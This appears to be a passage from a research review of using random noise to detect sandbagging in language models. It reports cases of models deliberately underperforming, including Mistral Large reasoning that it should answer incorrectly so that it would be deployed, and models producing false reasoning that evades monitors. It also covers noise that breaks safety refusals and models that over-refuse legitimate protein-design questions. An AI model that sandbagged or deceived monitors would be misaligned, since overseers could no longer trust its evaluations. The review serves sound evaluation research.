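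Most of the recovered facts appear rarely in GPT-J's training data. Sharma and colleagues also found that the deleted components, on their own, often produced a wrong answer of the right type, such as another language when the question asked for someone's mother tongue. They suggest that the large and small components favour different answers, and that this conflict makes the full model give a generic answer.

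GPT-J's original answers to these questions were often common words like "the" or "of". Its gain on CounterFact therefore came partly from questions it had not really answered, a failure closer to the formatting problems described earlier than to a false belief.

Some of the other gains may reflect a change in how often the model gives each answer. On the epistemic reasoning test, which has two possible answers, GPT-J and a very different model, RoBERTa, both started at exactly 37.1%. This would happen if both gave the same answer to every question. Always giving the other answer would score 62.9%, and Llama 2 scored 63.4% after LASER, so it may not have become any better at judging individual questions.

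LASER also made GPT-J slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 4.8 to at most 5.0.

Later work gives the method mixed support. *LIFT the Veil for the Truth* (2025) used rank reduction to choose which weights to fine-tune, and keeping the largest components worked better than keeping random or small ones. *Low-Rank Tensor Approximation of Weights in Large Language Models* (2026) extends LASER, but presents it mainly as a way to compress a model while maintaining its performance. Deng applied a similar reduction to late layers of Qwen2.5-7B, and accuracy fell from 96.7% to 93.8%. The drop shows that the components LASER deletes can support right answers as well as wrong ones. It doesn't refute LASER, because Deng didn't search for the best edit and the model had almost no room to improve.

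LASER removes the conflicting components of a matrix, whereas noise leaves them in place and adds a random amount to the matrix's output. LASER is therefore good evidence that honest models can have right answers hidden under interference, but much weaker evidence that random noise will uncover them.

### Noise, a planted hint and Santa Claus

Roger's 2025 experiments did use random noise, on the activations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In the first, he gave the model a series of two-option multiplication problems, such as 17 × 14, in which a small black square marked the right option in every problem but the last. The last problem involved two seven-digit numbers, and the square marked the wrong option. Without room to work out the product, Qwen usually chose the marked option.

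Roger then asked the model for an honest explanation of the answer. Normally, it rarely mentioned the square. It mentioned the square more often with noise, and more often still with MELBO, a method that trains vectors to have a large effect on the model. When he removed the squares from the prompt, the model never mentioned them, so noise wasn't simply making it talk about squares at random.

But this experiment can't show whether noise made the model more accurate. The prompt already contained the start of the model's reply, including its choice of the wrong option, so noise could affect only the explanation. Roger counted an explanation as faithful if it contained the words "square" and "mark", which is a reasonable shortcut but accepts some confused explanations. In one of his examples, the noised model mentioned the marks and then argued for the option that the prewritten reply hadn't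 chosen.

The second experiment used the question "I am 4. How does Santa create gifts?" Qwen normally described a workshop at the North Pole with elves. Under noise, its replies more often contained the word "fiction", for example when it explained that Santa is a fictional character. Roger uses this setup as a stand-in for situations where a model lies.

Again, noise didn't improve the model's ability. Presumably the ordinary model can already identify Santa as fictional, and its reply keeps up the story for a child, as many adults would. The reply wasn't a failed attempt at a factual answer. Noise made the model keep up the story less often, which is interesting for anyone trying to elicit information that a model leaves out of its answers.

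To measure accuracy in the hint experiment, an evaluator would have to have the noised model choose the option itself on many problems with misleading squares. If the squares pushed the model's accuracy below chance, noise could raise its score just by making it guess at random. Only a score clearly above 50% would show that noise had restored some of the model's ability to answer from the numbers. Its score on the same problems without squares would show how much of that ability there was to restore.

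## Refusals, hedging and abstention that noise weakens

A model also loses marks when it holds back an answer it could have given. It may refuse because the question looks dangerous, hedge so much that it never commits, or abstain by replying "I don't know". Graders usually mark all three wrong. If noise makes the model answer more often, its score rises, although the noise adds no knowledge.

### How graders treat missing answers

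*JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, counts every refusal and unreadable answer as incorrect. Its score therefore measures how much of the test a model gets done, and a model can't raise its apparent accuracy by skipping the hard questions. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), which tests AI agents on biosecurity tasks, leaves refused runs out of the pass rate, so the rate measures how good an agent's answers are when it gives them.

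Whether refusals are counted as wrong or left out can reverse a ranking. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) compared Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 with three other models. Fable 5 refused 17.4% of the questions on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and 20.0% of those on PubMedQA, which covers biomedical research. The other three refused at most 0.4% on the text benchmarks. On every benchmark where Fable 5 refused a non-negligible share of the questions, it came last when refusals counted as wrong and first when they were left out.

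On MedQA, Fable 5 missed 258 of 1,273 questions, and 222 of those misses were refusals. It scored 79.7% overall but 96.6% on the questions it answered. If a noised copy answered every question with 96.6% accuracy, the improvement ratio would be 1.21, about the same as the lowest ratios for sandbagging models in the first noise study.

The refused questions could be harder than the rest, but probably not by much. All three other models correctly answered 215 of the 258 questions that Fable 5 missed, and these must include at least 179 of the refused ones. If the noised copy got only those 179 right, the ratio would still be 1.18. (This is hypothetical, since only someone with access to Fable 5's weights or activations could run the test.)

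In general, if a model refuses a share $a$ of the questions, and the refused questions are no harder for it than the others, removing all the refusals multiplies its score by

$$\frac{1}{1-a}$$

A model that refuses half of a test could double its score.

### A gain made mostly of guesses

Abstentions differ from refusals because a model that says it doesn't know may well be right about that. Suppose a model takes a test of 1,000 questions. It gets 600 right and 200 wrong, and answers "I don't know" to the other 200. Noise then makes it answer those 200 too, and it gets 35% of them right. Its score rises from 60% to 67%, a ratio of 1.12, but its errors also rise, from 200 to 330.

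If the grader had excluded abstentions, the same change would have looked like a loss, because accuracy on answered questions falls from 75% to 67%. If the questions have four options, blind guessing would have got 50 of the 200 right, so only about 20 of the 70 extra marks reflect information in the model. The gain would still show up on held-out questions, as long as the noised copy kept guessing.

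Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that right-or-wrong grading rewards this kind of guessing. If a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". In their hypothetical comparison of two otherwise identical models, the one that always guesses outscores the one that admits when it is unsure. In the example above, noise turns a model that admits when it is unsure into one that always guesses.

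They also checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The nine include GPQA, BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro, which are used throughout the research on sandbagging. The exception, WildBench, uses a graded scale that may give partial credit for abstaining.

Their proposed remedy is to tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold $t$, and to deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. A guess with probability $p$ of being right then has an expected score of

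$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. An evaluator can use the same penalty to rescore a noise test. In the example, the total points would be:

| Confidence threshold $t$ | Penalty per error | Without noise | With noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0 | 600 | 670 |
| 25% | 1/3 | 533 | 560 |
| 50% | 1 | 400 | 340 |
| 75% | 3 | 0 | −320 |

(The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but its formula gives 3.) The noised copy scores higher than the original only when the threshold is below 35%, the accuracy of its extra answers. A model that had been hiding knowledge would do better, gaining points at every threshold in the table if 90% of its new answers were right.

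The argument also suggests a limit on how common these gains are. If developers tune their models to do well on benchmarks that reward guessing, the models should already guess most of the time, so noise has few abstentions to remove. The gains should be larger in models trained to admit uncertainty. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes training that gives the model a partial reward for saying "I don't know". Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without severely lowering performance, particularly in larger models. Adding noise to such a model might simply undo some of that training.

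### How often models refuse legitimate questions

Refusal rates vary widely between models. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models 141 prompts about designing proteins, a normal part of drug research. Each set of three prompts described the same kind of task for a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated organism. The system prompt told each model to answer as completely as possible.

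Refusal rates ranged from less than 1% to about 95%, with Kimi K2.6 refusing most often. Developers may want models to refuse some of the riskier prompts, but a third of the prompts involved only harmless human proteins. Even if Kimi refused all the others, it must have refused more than 80% of the harmless ones to reach 95% overall.

Models can be cautious without refusing outright. Across all the models, about 30% of responses were refusals, and another 16% were partial answers that left out something substantial and included explicit caveats. For the riskiest prompts, half of the 18 frontier models often hedged in this way. A grader with a checklist would deduct marks for the missing parts, but a count of refusals would not include these answers.

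These rates can't be used directly to predict the gain from noise, because some refusals come from outside the model. Providers often run filters that block a response before the user sees it, and Weidener and colleagues counted blocked responses as refusals. They think the high refusal rates of Anthropic's models depend more on how users access the models than on the weights. Noise in the weights can't switch off a separate filter, and an evaluator who runs the weights directly may not have the filter at all.

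When the researchers tried other wordings of the system prompt on a subset of the prompts, the refusal rates of the three non-Anthropic models they tested varied by 27 to 87 percentage points. If rewording can remove that many refusals, noise could plausibly remove some too.

### Refusals on multiple-choice tests

Refusals seem most likely to lower scores on tests of hazardous knowledge, but this depends on the format. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) studied WMDP, one of the exams in the first noise study. It tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which each have about eight billion parameters, on the questions in their original multiple-choice form and without the options.

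The models refused some questions in most of the open-ended runs. With the options restored, they almost never refused these questions, and they got about the same share right as they did of the questions they never refused. So the refused questions were no harder for the models, which is the assumption behind the formula $1/(1-a)$.

Refusals therefore probably explain little of the gains on multiple-choice WMDP in the first noise study, although that study used different models. They could matter much more on open-ended questions, or in multi-step agent tasks where a single refusal ends the attempt. The comparison also shows that evaluators can get past refusals without noise by asking the same question with answer options.

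### What noise does to refusals

Shahani and Scheutz (2025) found direct evidence that noise can weaken refusals. In *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, they added Gaussian noise to the activations of several open models and gave them harmful requests that such models normally refuse. The rate of harmful outputs rose in most of the models, by up to 27%. They think refusals are fragile because developers usually add them in a late stage of training that changes the model only slightly.

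Qwen2.5 was the exception. As the noise increased, it went straight from coherent refusals to incoherent text or no output. It evidently lost the ability to write coherently before it stopped refusing, so a noise test would be unlikely to recover answers that it had refused. Shahani and Scheutz suggest that an extra stage of reinforcement learning made its refusals more robust, but one model is weak evidence for that. They found no consistent link between a model's size and how well its refusals withstood noise.

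Their results don't show that noise raises exam scores by removing refusals. They used a second model to classify each output as safe or unsafe, but an unsafe output can still be full of mistakes. They also didn't measure how often the models needlessly refused ordinary questions or said "I don't know". Noise might affect a refusal of an obviously harmful request differently from a cautious reply to a medical question.

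For the score to rise, the model's ability also has to survive the noise. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave 15 competition maths problems to a reasoning model, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The average numbers of answers were:

| Noise | Correct | Arithmetic errors | Unfinished |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| Moderate (best result) | 4.2 | 2.4 | 8.4 |
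| Highest level tested | 1.4 | 1 | 12.6 |

Moderate noise left the model's ability about intact. The researchers noticed that noise seemed to interrupt loops in which the model kept correcting itself, which is a small piece of direct evidence that noise can reduce the loops described earlier. But nearly all of the extra finished answers were wrong, so noise mostly replaced missing answers with errors, as in the example with 200 abstentions.

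### Training models not to refuse

Training models not to refuse didn't raise their scores in the UK AI Security Institute's auditing game, which suggests that refusals weren't losing them many marks. The investigators fine-tuned the models on about 4,000 examples of helpful answers to harmful requests. The sandbagging models' refusal rates soon dropped to near zero, but their scores on most of the tests fell. The honest models' scores didn't rise either. Taylor and colleagues tried other training settings after the game and still found no significant gains.

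This is good evidence that refusals didn't account for the missing points in that study. The fine-tuning also damaged other abilities, especially in the two tests that required tools, so it could have recovered a few refused answers while losing more points elsewhere. But there were probably few refused answers to recover. Llama 3.3 70B, the model behind both sandbaggers, didn't explicitly refuse anything in these tests. In Weidener and colleagues' experiments, it refused less than 1% of the main prompts, and only one of 75 attempts at prompts that a well-behaved model should refuse.

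The result is weaker evidence about other models and tests. Most of the game's tests had nothing to do with dangerous knowledge, and a model like Fable 5 has many more refusals that it could lose. Taylor and colleagues point out that the earlier studies in which this training worked often used examples much closer to the test questions, which makes a gain more likely but also risks improving honest models.

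One variant in the game did produce a false positive. To limit the damage from the fine-tuning, the investigators mixed in transcripts from the unaltered model. The honest reference model, Llama 3.1 8B, then scored 9% higher, and they abandoned the method. In a later attempt, mixing in the model's responses to ordinary chat prompts made no noticeable difference, so it's unclear what caused the rise.

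### A refusal feature without refusals

An honest model can look as if it is withholding answers even when it never refuses. After the game, Taylor and colleagues examined some of the models with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into thousands of components called features. Each feature tends to activate on a particular kind of text, and an automated system gives it a short label.

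The researchers ranked the features of the original Llama 3.3 70B by their total activation during the tests. The top feature, labelled "The assistant is explaining why it cannot fulfill an unethical request", scored 321, compared with 188 for the next. It wasn't among the top 20 on ordinary chat requests.

An auditor could easily misread this. The feature is about refusing and is much more active in tests than in ordinary conversation, yet the transcripts contain no refusals. That is roughly what one might expect from a model that secretly holds back when tested. If noise also raised the model's score, the two findings would seem to support each other, even though nobody had trained the model to sandbag.

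The comparison with the sandbagging models shows how misleading the feature would be. Its total activation was 144 in Oak, less than half as much as in the honest original. It didn't make the top ten in Cedar, which sandbags on most tasks, so its total there was below 96. An auditor who treated this feature as a sign of sandbagging would have ranked the honest model as the most suspicious of the three and Cedar as the least. (The totals may cover slightly different numbers of transcripts, but the differences are large.)

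There are several innocent explanations. The label may be inaccurate, since it only summarises the kind of text that activates the feature. The feature may respond to something that test questions share with forbidden requests, such as hacking in the capture-the-flag challenges. Or the model may lean slightly towards refusing without refusal ever becoming its top choice. That could still affect the score if the model's answers became more cautious or less complete as a result.

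One could test this by switching the feature off and seeing whether the scores change. Taylor and colleagues suggest this kind of experiment for suspicious features in general, but they didn't run it. Without it, we can't conclude from the feature's activity that caution lowered the model's scores.

### Is a refusal a form of concealment?

Read literally, Tice and colleagues' definition of sandbagging covers many refusals, because it includes underperformance that a developer causes deliberately. The developer trained the model not to use an ability it has for certain requests, which lowers its score. Why the score is too low matters little to someone testing whether a model could help make a weapon, because users get the full ability if the refusals fail once the model is in use.

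But an ordinary refusal is visible in the transcript, so the evaluator can count the refusals and treat the score as a lower limit. Sandbagging, as Taylor and colleagues define it, means a model "concealing its true capabilities" in a way that could mislead developers and auditors. A password-locked model, for example, gives a wrong answer that looks like its best attempt. Refusals also have a different purpose, since they are meant to keep dangerous help from users and lower the test score only as a side effect.

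On balance, an open refusal is better described as under-elicitation with a known cause. The model has a policy about which requests to help with but none of scoring below its ability, so it still counts as honest in the sense used for control models. A noise test that flags the model has produced a false positive, although the evaluator has learned something about how easily the refusals break.

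The distinction is less clear when the caution is hard to see. Weidener and colleagues' list of reasons for refusing includes replies that the model can't do a task, as opposed to replies that it shouldn't. If the model can do the task, such a reply misleads the evaluator about its ability, whatever the developer intended. A hedged answer that leaves out the important step without saying so also misleads the evaluator.

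Taylor and colleagues warn that if developers train a model only against explicit refusals, it might learn to underperform quietly instead. Noise might then raise its score, and the evaluator would find no refusals in the transcripts to explain the gain.

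## Abilities suppressed by training and abilities withheld on purpose

Training can stop a model from using an ability that remains in its weights. A small disturbance may then restore the ability and raise the score, much as it does in a sandbagging model. The model may not have used the ability because of an accident of training, a developer's attempt to erase it, or the model's own reasoning about the consequences of a good score.

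### Knowledge that returns when the weights are rounded

Unlearning is extra training meant to make a model forget specific material, such as copyrighted books or knowledge that could help someone build weapons. A common method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by changing the weights so that the model becomes less likely to produce that material. Used alone, it ruins the model, so developers take very small training steps and add a second objective that protects the model's other knowledge.

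Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that rounding an unlearned model's weights to four bits brings back much of the forgotten material. Models unlearned with methods that protect other knowledge retained on average 21% of the target material before rounding and 83% after. Rounding to eight bits made little difference.

The rounding rule is

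$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \mathrm{Round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

where $N$ is the number of bits and $\Delta$ is the gap between neighbouring rounded values. If the largest weight in a group is 200, the gap is 25 at four bits and about 1.6 at eight. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 3 to 4. Four-bit rounding turns both values into 0, so the move disappears. Eight-bit rounding gives 3.1 and 4.7, which are still different. Zhang and colleagues conclude that four-bit rounding makes the unlearned model nearly identical to the rounded original, which still has the knowledge.

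This may not be the whole explanation, because some weights lie close to a rounding boundary. A weight that moves from 12 to 13 rounds to 25 instead of 0. If the weights are spread evenly between boundaries, a move of 1 crosses a boundary 4% of the time and becomes a jump of 25, so the average move is still 1. Rounding may therefore work partly by adding random error that overwhelms a careful adjustment. Gaussian noise could do that too, but it can't return weights to their old values. The main experiments didn't include Gaussian noise, so they don't show how much a noise test would recover.

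In one experiment, the model was meant to forget the Harry Potter novels. The scores below, from 0 to 100, measure word overlap with the correct text before and after four-bit rounding. The last column covers related material that the model was supposed to keep.

| Model | Reciting the novels | Questions about the novels | Questions on material to keep |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 99.8 → 85.3 | 59.4 → 36.8 | 66.9 → 50.5 |
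| Fine-tuned without the novels | 14.3 → 13.6 | 28.9 → 24.1 | 74.5 → 62.0 |
| Gradient ascent, holding other predictions steady | 13.0 → 75.6 | 15.1 → 34.6 | 33.7 → 51.3 |
| Gradient ascent, training on the material to keep | 0.0 → 17.9 | 2.9 → 33.7 | 44.2 → 51.9 |

The third model clearly still had the novels in its weights, because after rounding it recited them far better than a model fine-tuned without them. The evidence for the fourth model is weaker. Its score on questions about the novels rose by 31 points, but unlearning had pushed it about 21 points below the model fine-tuned without the novels, so it ended only about 10 points above that model.

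The last column is the most relevant to noise tests. Training was not meant to lower the third model's score on the material to keep, but that score had dropped to 33.7. Rounding raised it to 51.3, an improvement ratio of 1.52. The same rounding lowered the original model's score by 16 points, so it damaged the ability somewhat and the suppression much more. Tice and colleagues expect this pattern from sandbagging, but here the suppression was a side effect of training.

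The material the model was trained to forget is harder to classify. The developers wanted to erase it, not hide it from an evaluator. But gradient ascent trains the model to make correct answers unlikely, which is close to a learned policy of scoring low on that topic.

Methods other than rounding can also bring unlearned knowledge back. In *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025), ordinary instruction tuning on unrelated data restored a model's memory of news articles. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) describes recovering knowledge by emphasising certain key words in the prompt, without changing the weights.

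Some other unlearned models do not recover the knowledge after rounding. Zhang and colleagues took larger training steps, but only in the parts of the model most relevant to the novels. For one method, this cut the recitation score after four-bit rounding from 66.0 to 0.0, but it also cut the unrounded model's score on the material it was meant to retain, from 57.0 to 46.1. *KUDA* (2026) presents an unlearning method that remained effective after four-bit and eight-bit rounding, including on hazardous knowledge from WMDP. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that, with its method, four-bit rounding raised the score on questions about forgotten news articles by 9.4 points but lowered the score on forgotten books by 5.4. How easily the knowledge returns therefore depends heavily on the training method, even when the developer's purpose is the same.

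### Reasoning that later training switches off

Ordinary fine-tuning can also suppress abilities unintentionally. Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on medical exam questions, and its GSM8K score fell from 93.0% to 1.1%. Moving the weights partway back towards the original recovered 92.3% of the loss, raising the score to about 86%. Their own method splits the weight change into simple components, much as LASER does with a whole weight matrix, and keeps only the largest. It recovered 87.6% of the loss.

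They argue that the large components carry what the training was meant to teach, while the small ones are mostly random effects of training on small batches of examples. If so, something like noise helped cause the collapse, and removing it repaired the model. Some of the collapse may also have been a formatting problem, since a model drilled on multiple-choice questions might answer a maths problem in a form the grader rejects. Both repairs require the original weights, and neither adds random noise.

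Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, shows that this kind of damage can stay hidden until the next round of training. He trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B-Base on its own correct solutions to maths problems. One copy saw 579 solutions about eight times each, a second saw 4,480 solutions once each, and a third saw the first copy's problems just as often but with a new solution each time. He then trained all three on something unrelated and tested them on 221 competition problems. The scores, in percent, were:

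| Solutions in the maths training | Before the unrelated training | After one pass of instruction tuning | After a short, harsh version | After harsh training on bare answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Few, repeated | 95.4 | 86.0 | 59.3 | 22.5 |
| Many, seen once | 94.6 | 94.8 | 94.7 | 94.8 |
| Few problems, new solutions | 94.6 | 95.0 | 94.9 | 94.2 |

The first copy still had most of the ability it seemed to have lost. After the harsh instruction tuning, one update on worked solutions raised its score from 59.3% to 84.7%, and five updates closed 98% of the gap to the second copy. Twenty updates on ordinary chat responses did equally well. Those responses contained almost no mathematics and mainly showed the format of reasoning before answering.

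Sheikh first tried a weaker method, adding the word "Wait" whenever the model stopped too early. This recovered 41% of the extra loss after the instruction tuning but only 6.5% after the training on bare answers. By a criterion he had set in advance, that result was evidence of lost competence, but the retraining later overturned this conclusion.

For every score in the table, Sheikh started the model's reply with the marker that opens its reasoning block. When he let the models reply freely after the harsh instruction tuning, none of those he checked opened the block, and each solved about a third of the problems or fewer. Even the undamaged second copy could therefore roughly triple its score if something made it start reasoning. If noise did this, an evaluator would measure a ratio near 3 in a model that nobody had taught to hide anything.

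It isn't clear that noise would have the same effect. Sheikh's updates moved the weights in a direction calculated to help, whereas a random change would move them in a useful direction only by luck. Luck would be enough if dozens of different directions could make a model start reasoning, but neither Sheikh nor Abro and Tahir tested random changes.

Safety training can cause a similar loss. *Safety Tax* (2025) describes reasoning models that became safer but less accurate on three reasoning benchmarks after training on safety data. However, *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that low-rank adapters made models safer without compromising their reasoning. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), safety data closer to the model's own way of writing improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% compared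 with ordinary training on direct refusals. These two studies show how to avoid the loss, so they provide only indirect evidence that a small change could reverse it afterwards.

Sometimes a single instruction restores a suppressed behaviour. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) tested whether models could listen to someone without giving unwanted advice. GPT-5 scored 5.9 by default, below GPT-4.1's 8.3, but 9.3 when instructed not to advise unless asked. So GPT-5 had the ability but didn't use it by default. The paper leaves open whether training caused this, because only the developer could check.

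### A model that wrote down its reasons

The Mistral Large experiment described earlier provides direct evidence that the model withheld its ability on purpose. The model scored 66.6% when told that a good score would prevent its deployment, and two copies with added noise got all 30 problems right. Tice and colleagues print a sample of the model's reasoning, picked at random from its wrong answers. In it, the model mentions the 5% threshold, writes that a correct answer might jeopardise its deployment, and decides to answer incorrectly. They found similar reasoning with all five seeds.

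The control used the same prompt with the note reversed, so that it said a score below 95% would prevent deployment. The improvement ratio under noise was 1.075, compared with 1.515 with the original note. On 30 problems, a ratio of 1.075 is a gain of about two, probably from 28 to 30, which could easily be luck. Without noise, the model solved about eight fewer problems with the original note than with the reversed one.

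We can identify the purpose from that difference and the written reasons, but not from the gain from noise. The score would also have risen from 20 to 30 if a grader had rejected ten of the model's correct answers because of their format and noise had fixed the format. Gan and Isola's vote of noised Qwen copies reached a slightly higher ratio than Mistral Large, mostly through formatting.

Nobody told the model to underperform, but the setup did encourage it to think about the note. The researchers told it in the prompt to think critically about the consequences of its actions, and they had already written the steps in which it opened the file.

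The model's strategy was also inconsistent. To stay below 5%, it could have got at most one of the 30 problems right, but it got 20. Each problem came in a separate prompt, so the model had to decide each time whether to fail on purpose, and it apparently did so on about a quarter of them. Noise only had to push it toward the choice it already made on most problems.

The incentive did not appear in the reasoning of the noised copies that succeeded. Noise may have disrupted a plan to underperform, or it may just have made the model attend less to a long note and go straight to the question. In the second case, noise could also help an honest model whose prompt contained a distracting but harmless note.

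A model's written reasoning is also limited as evidence about sandbagging. Cacioli cites a finding that frontier models could sandbag without a monitor of their reasoning noticing in 16–36% of cases, by making up false reasoning. Innocent-looking reasoning therefore doesn't rule out sandbagging, and neither does missing reasoning. *Propensities Please* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on synthetic documents severely damaged models' ability to reason through tests of their alignment, even when the documents were unrelated to the tests, while scores on capability tests such as GPQA barely changed.

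Asking the model directly is also unreliable. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked ordinary models 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct falsely confessed on three, including one about being trained to imitate a weaker model, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct falsely confessed on six. The evidence against Mistral Large is stronger than such a confession because the reason it gave explained particular wrong answers, and reversing the incentive removed most of the errors.

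### Locked models and a failed noise test

Password-locked models fall between these cases. They withhold answers because of a trained rule, but they presumably have no goal that the rule serves. Weight noise can still raise their scores. In experiments by Tice and colleagues, a locked DeepSeek maths model had an average ratio of 5.0 on GSM8K, and 1.000 when the prompt included the password. A locked Mistral-7B had a ratio of 3.12 on WMDP, and 1.01 with the password.

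The ratio of 5.0 may be less impressive than it sounds, because the DeepSeek model had learned to imitate a much weaker one and its baseline was probably very low. If the baseline was 4%, a ratio of 5 means a score of 20%, far below what a good maths model can do. The standard error of the ratio was also large, at 1.7.

Roger tried activation noise on a locked maths model from the same line of research, using a harder test. The noise brought no gain on 32 competition problems at temperature 0, and at temperature 1 the best of 100 random vectors gave only a small gain. With the password, the model kept most of its ability until the noise became too large. Both the ability and the lock therefore survived over much of the range Roger tested, so the noise didn't fail simply because it destroyed the ability.

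He then tried to build on the rare successes. He generated 640 solutions under noise, kept 64, fine-tuned the model on those, and repeated the process. This never really worked better than the same procedure without noise.

The same kind of noise worked better on an unlocked Qwen model that Roger told to answer like a toddler who can't count well. Noise clearly helped when the model had to answer arithmetic questions immediately, but the gain was moderate when it could reason step by step, partly because it often reasoned carefully anyway, despite the instruction.

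Roger's locked model was built to withhold its ability, so the test at temperature 0 would have given a false negative. The two locked-model results may differ because Tice and colleagues disturbed weights throughout the model while Roger disturbed one layer, or because GSM8K solutions are shorter and easier to recover than solutions to competition problems.

### Is concealment more fragile than ability?

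Let $a$ be the share of questions a model can solve under a given amount of noise, and $h$ the share of those solutions that something prevents it from giving. Its score is

$$a\,(1 - h)$$

Suppose a model's accuracy when it uses its ability, $a$, is 80%, and the share of questions on which that ability is suppressed, $h$, is 50%. Its score is then 40%. If noise lowers $a$ to 70% and $h$ to 20%, the score rises to 56%. If noise lowers $a$ to 50% and $h$ only to 40%, the score falls to 30%. Noise raises the score when the gain from weaker suppression outweighs the loss of ability, whether the suppression comes from deliberate wrong answers, a side effect of unlearning or a habit of replying without reasoning.

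There is fairly good evidence that noise disrupts prompted sandbagging before it disrupts the underlying ability. Tice and colleagues checked how often a sweep with a single noise seed raised a sandbagging model's ratio above the highest ratio of its honest version. This happened 82% of the time overall, but only 58% of the time on GSM8K, where the model has to write out a solution. Password-locking may withstand noise better in some models. Noise helped Roger's locked model less than the one he prompted to answer badly, although the locked model also had harder problems.

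Deliberate withholding may be fragile because it takes several steps. The model has to notice the test, connect it with the incentive, decide to fail and produce a plausible wrong answer. If each step has a 90% chance of surviving the noise, all four survive 66% of the time. But the ability being withheld can take even more steps. A ten-step solution with the same odds per step survives only 35% of the time, so on hard problems noise should often break the ability before it breaks the withholding.

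Another argument is that much of what developers add late in training is shallow. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, describes the hypothesis that some late training changes refusals and other visible behaviour more readily than it changes knowledge and reasoning. According to the survey, evidence from selected models is compatible with this hypothesis but isn't enough to show that such training affects only style.

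A trained restraint can also survive the loss of much of a model's reasoning ability. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) reports that removing parts of two models that mattered for reasoning badly damaged their reasoning but had almost no effect on how they handled harmful requests. The researchers chose which parts to remove, so this result doesn't show what random noise would damage first.

Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) provide the most direct comparison of different kinds of sandbagging in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*. They made three models with seven or eight billion parameters sandbag through prompting, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and circuit breaking, which scrambles the internal representations a task depends on. In their account, early layers encode the decision to sandbag along one direction in the model's activations, and a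 later layer uses that signal to determine the answer.

They then set the activations along that direction to their value when the model answers honestly. Changing a single layer recovered the ability in 28 of 33 runs with the first three kinds of sandbagging, and the median recovery on held-out questions was 96%. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) studies the same kind of intervention and treats circuit-broken models as the limit of what it can recover.

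If a single direction in the activations determines whether a model sandbags, Roger's weak results are less surprising, because a random change would rarely move the activations far in that direction. Tan and colleagues made a precise change, and they needed examples of honest behaviour to find it. Their results also suggest that sandbagging from a prompt and sandbagging from training can look much alike inside a model, which would make it harder to tell them apart by how they break down.

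Fragility could distinguish deliberate withholding from shallow training only if deliberate withholding broke in a distinctive way. So far, fragility seems to depend more on how the suppression got into the model than on whether it is deliberate. Unlearning is fragile when done with small steps and can be robust when done with larger ones, though the model has no goal of its own in either case. A goal that developed over long training might also be robust. Tice and colleagues say they don't know how well their results would apply to sandbagging that arises during training before deployment.

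A fair test would compare models that had lost the same number of points after similar amounts of training. Half would have lost them as a side effect of the training, and the other half would be failing deliberately in pursuit of a goal. If the second group's scores recovered with clearly less noise, recovery at low noise would be some evidence of intent. None of the studies described here made that comparison.

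## What a gain under noise shows, and which controls separate its causes

An evaluator can't tell whether a low score was intended from how easily it recovers under noise, so they have to find the cause of a gain another way. The table below compares the causes. The sizes of the gains for the two kinds of sandbagging come from Tice and colleagues and Taylor and colleagues. Nobody has measured the gains for loops, near misses, refusals and lost abilities under random noise, so those sizes come from calculations or from rounding the weights.

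| Cause of the gain | Typical size | On held-out questions | What changes in the transcripts | Simpler change with a similar effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Picking the luckiest draw | Ratio of 1.05–1.13 on 100 questions with a baseline of 65 | Disappears | Scattered answers, in both directions | Picking the best of many sampled runs |
| A copy that favours a better way of responding | 10 points or more in some copies of 12 of 18 models (Gröger and colleagues) | Survives | Probably the style of working | A little fine-tuning |
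| A format the grader accepts | 19 of the 30.6 points gained by a vote (Gan and Isola) | Survives | The final line | A lenient grader |
| Naming a common answer more often | 6.3% to 31.9% in a vote (Dufour and colleagues) | Survives if the answer key stays lopsided | One class or letter dominates | Always giving that answer |
| Escaping loops | From 1 or 2 points to 19, depending on how often the model loops | Should survive | Fewer answers reach the token limit | Sampling at a moderate temperature |
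| Overturning near misses | Ratio of up to 1.06 | Should survive | Complete answers change | A better prompt |
| Fewer refusals and abstentions | Ratio of 1.21 for Claude Fable 5 on MedQA, if noise removed every refusal | Should survive | Answers replace refusals | Adding answer options or rewording the prompt |
| Recovering an ability that training suppressed | Ratio of 1.52 after rounding (Zhang and colleagues) | Should survive | Lost knowledge or reasoning returns | Brief retraining |
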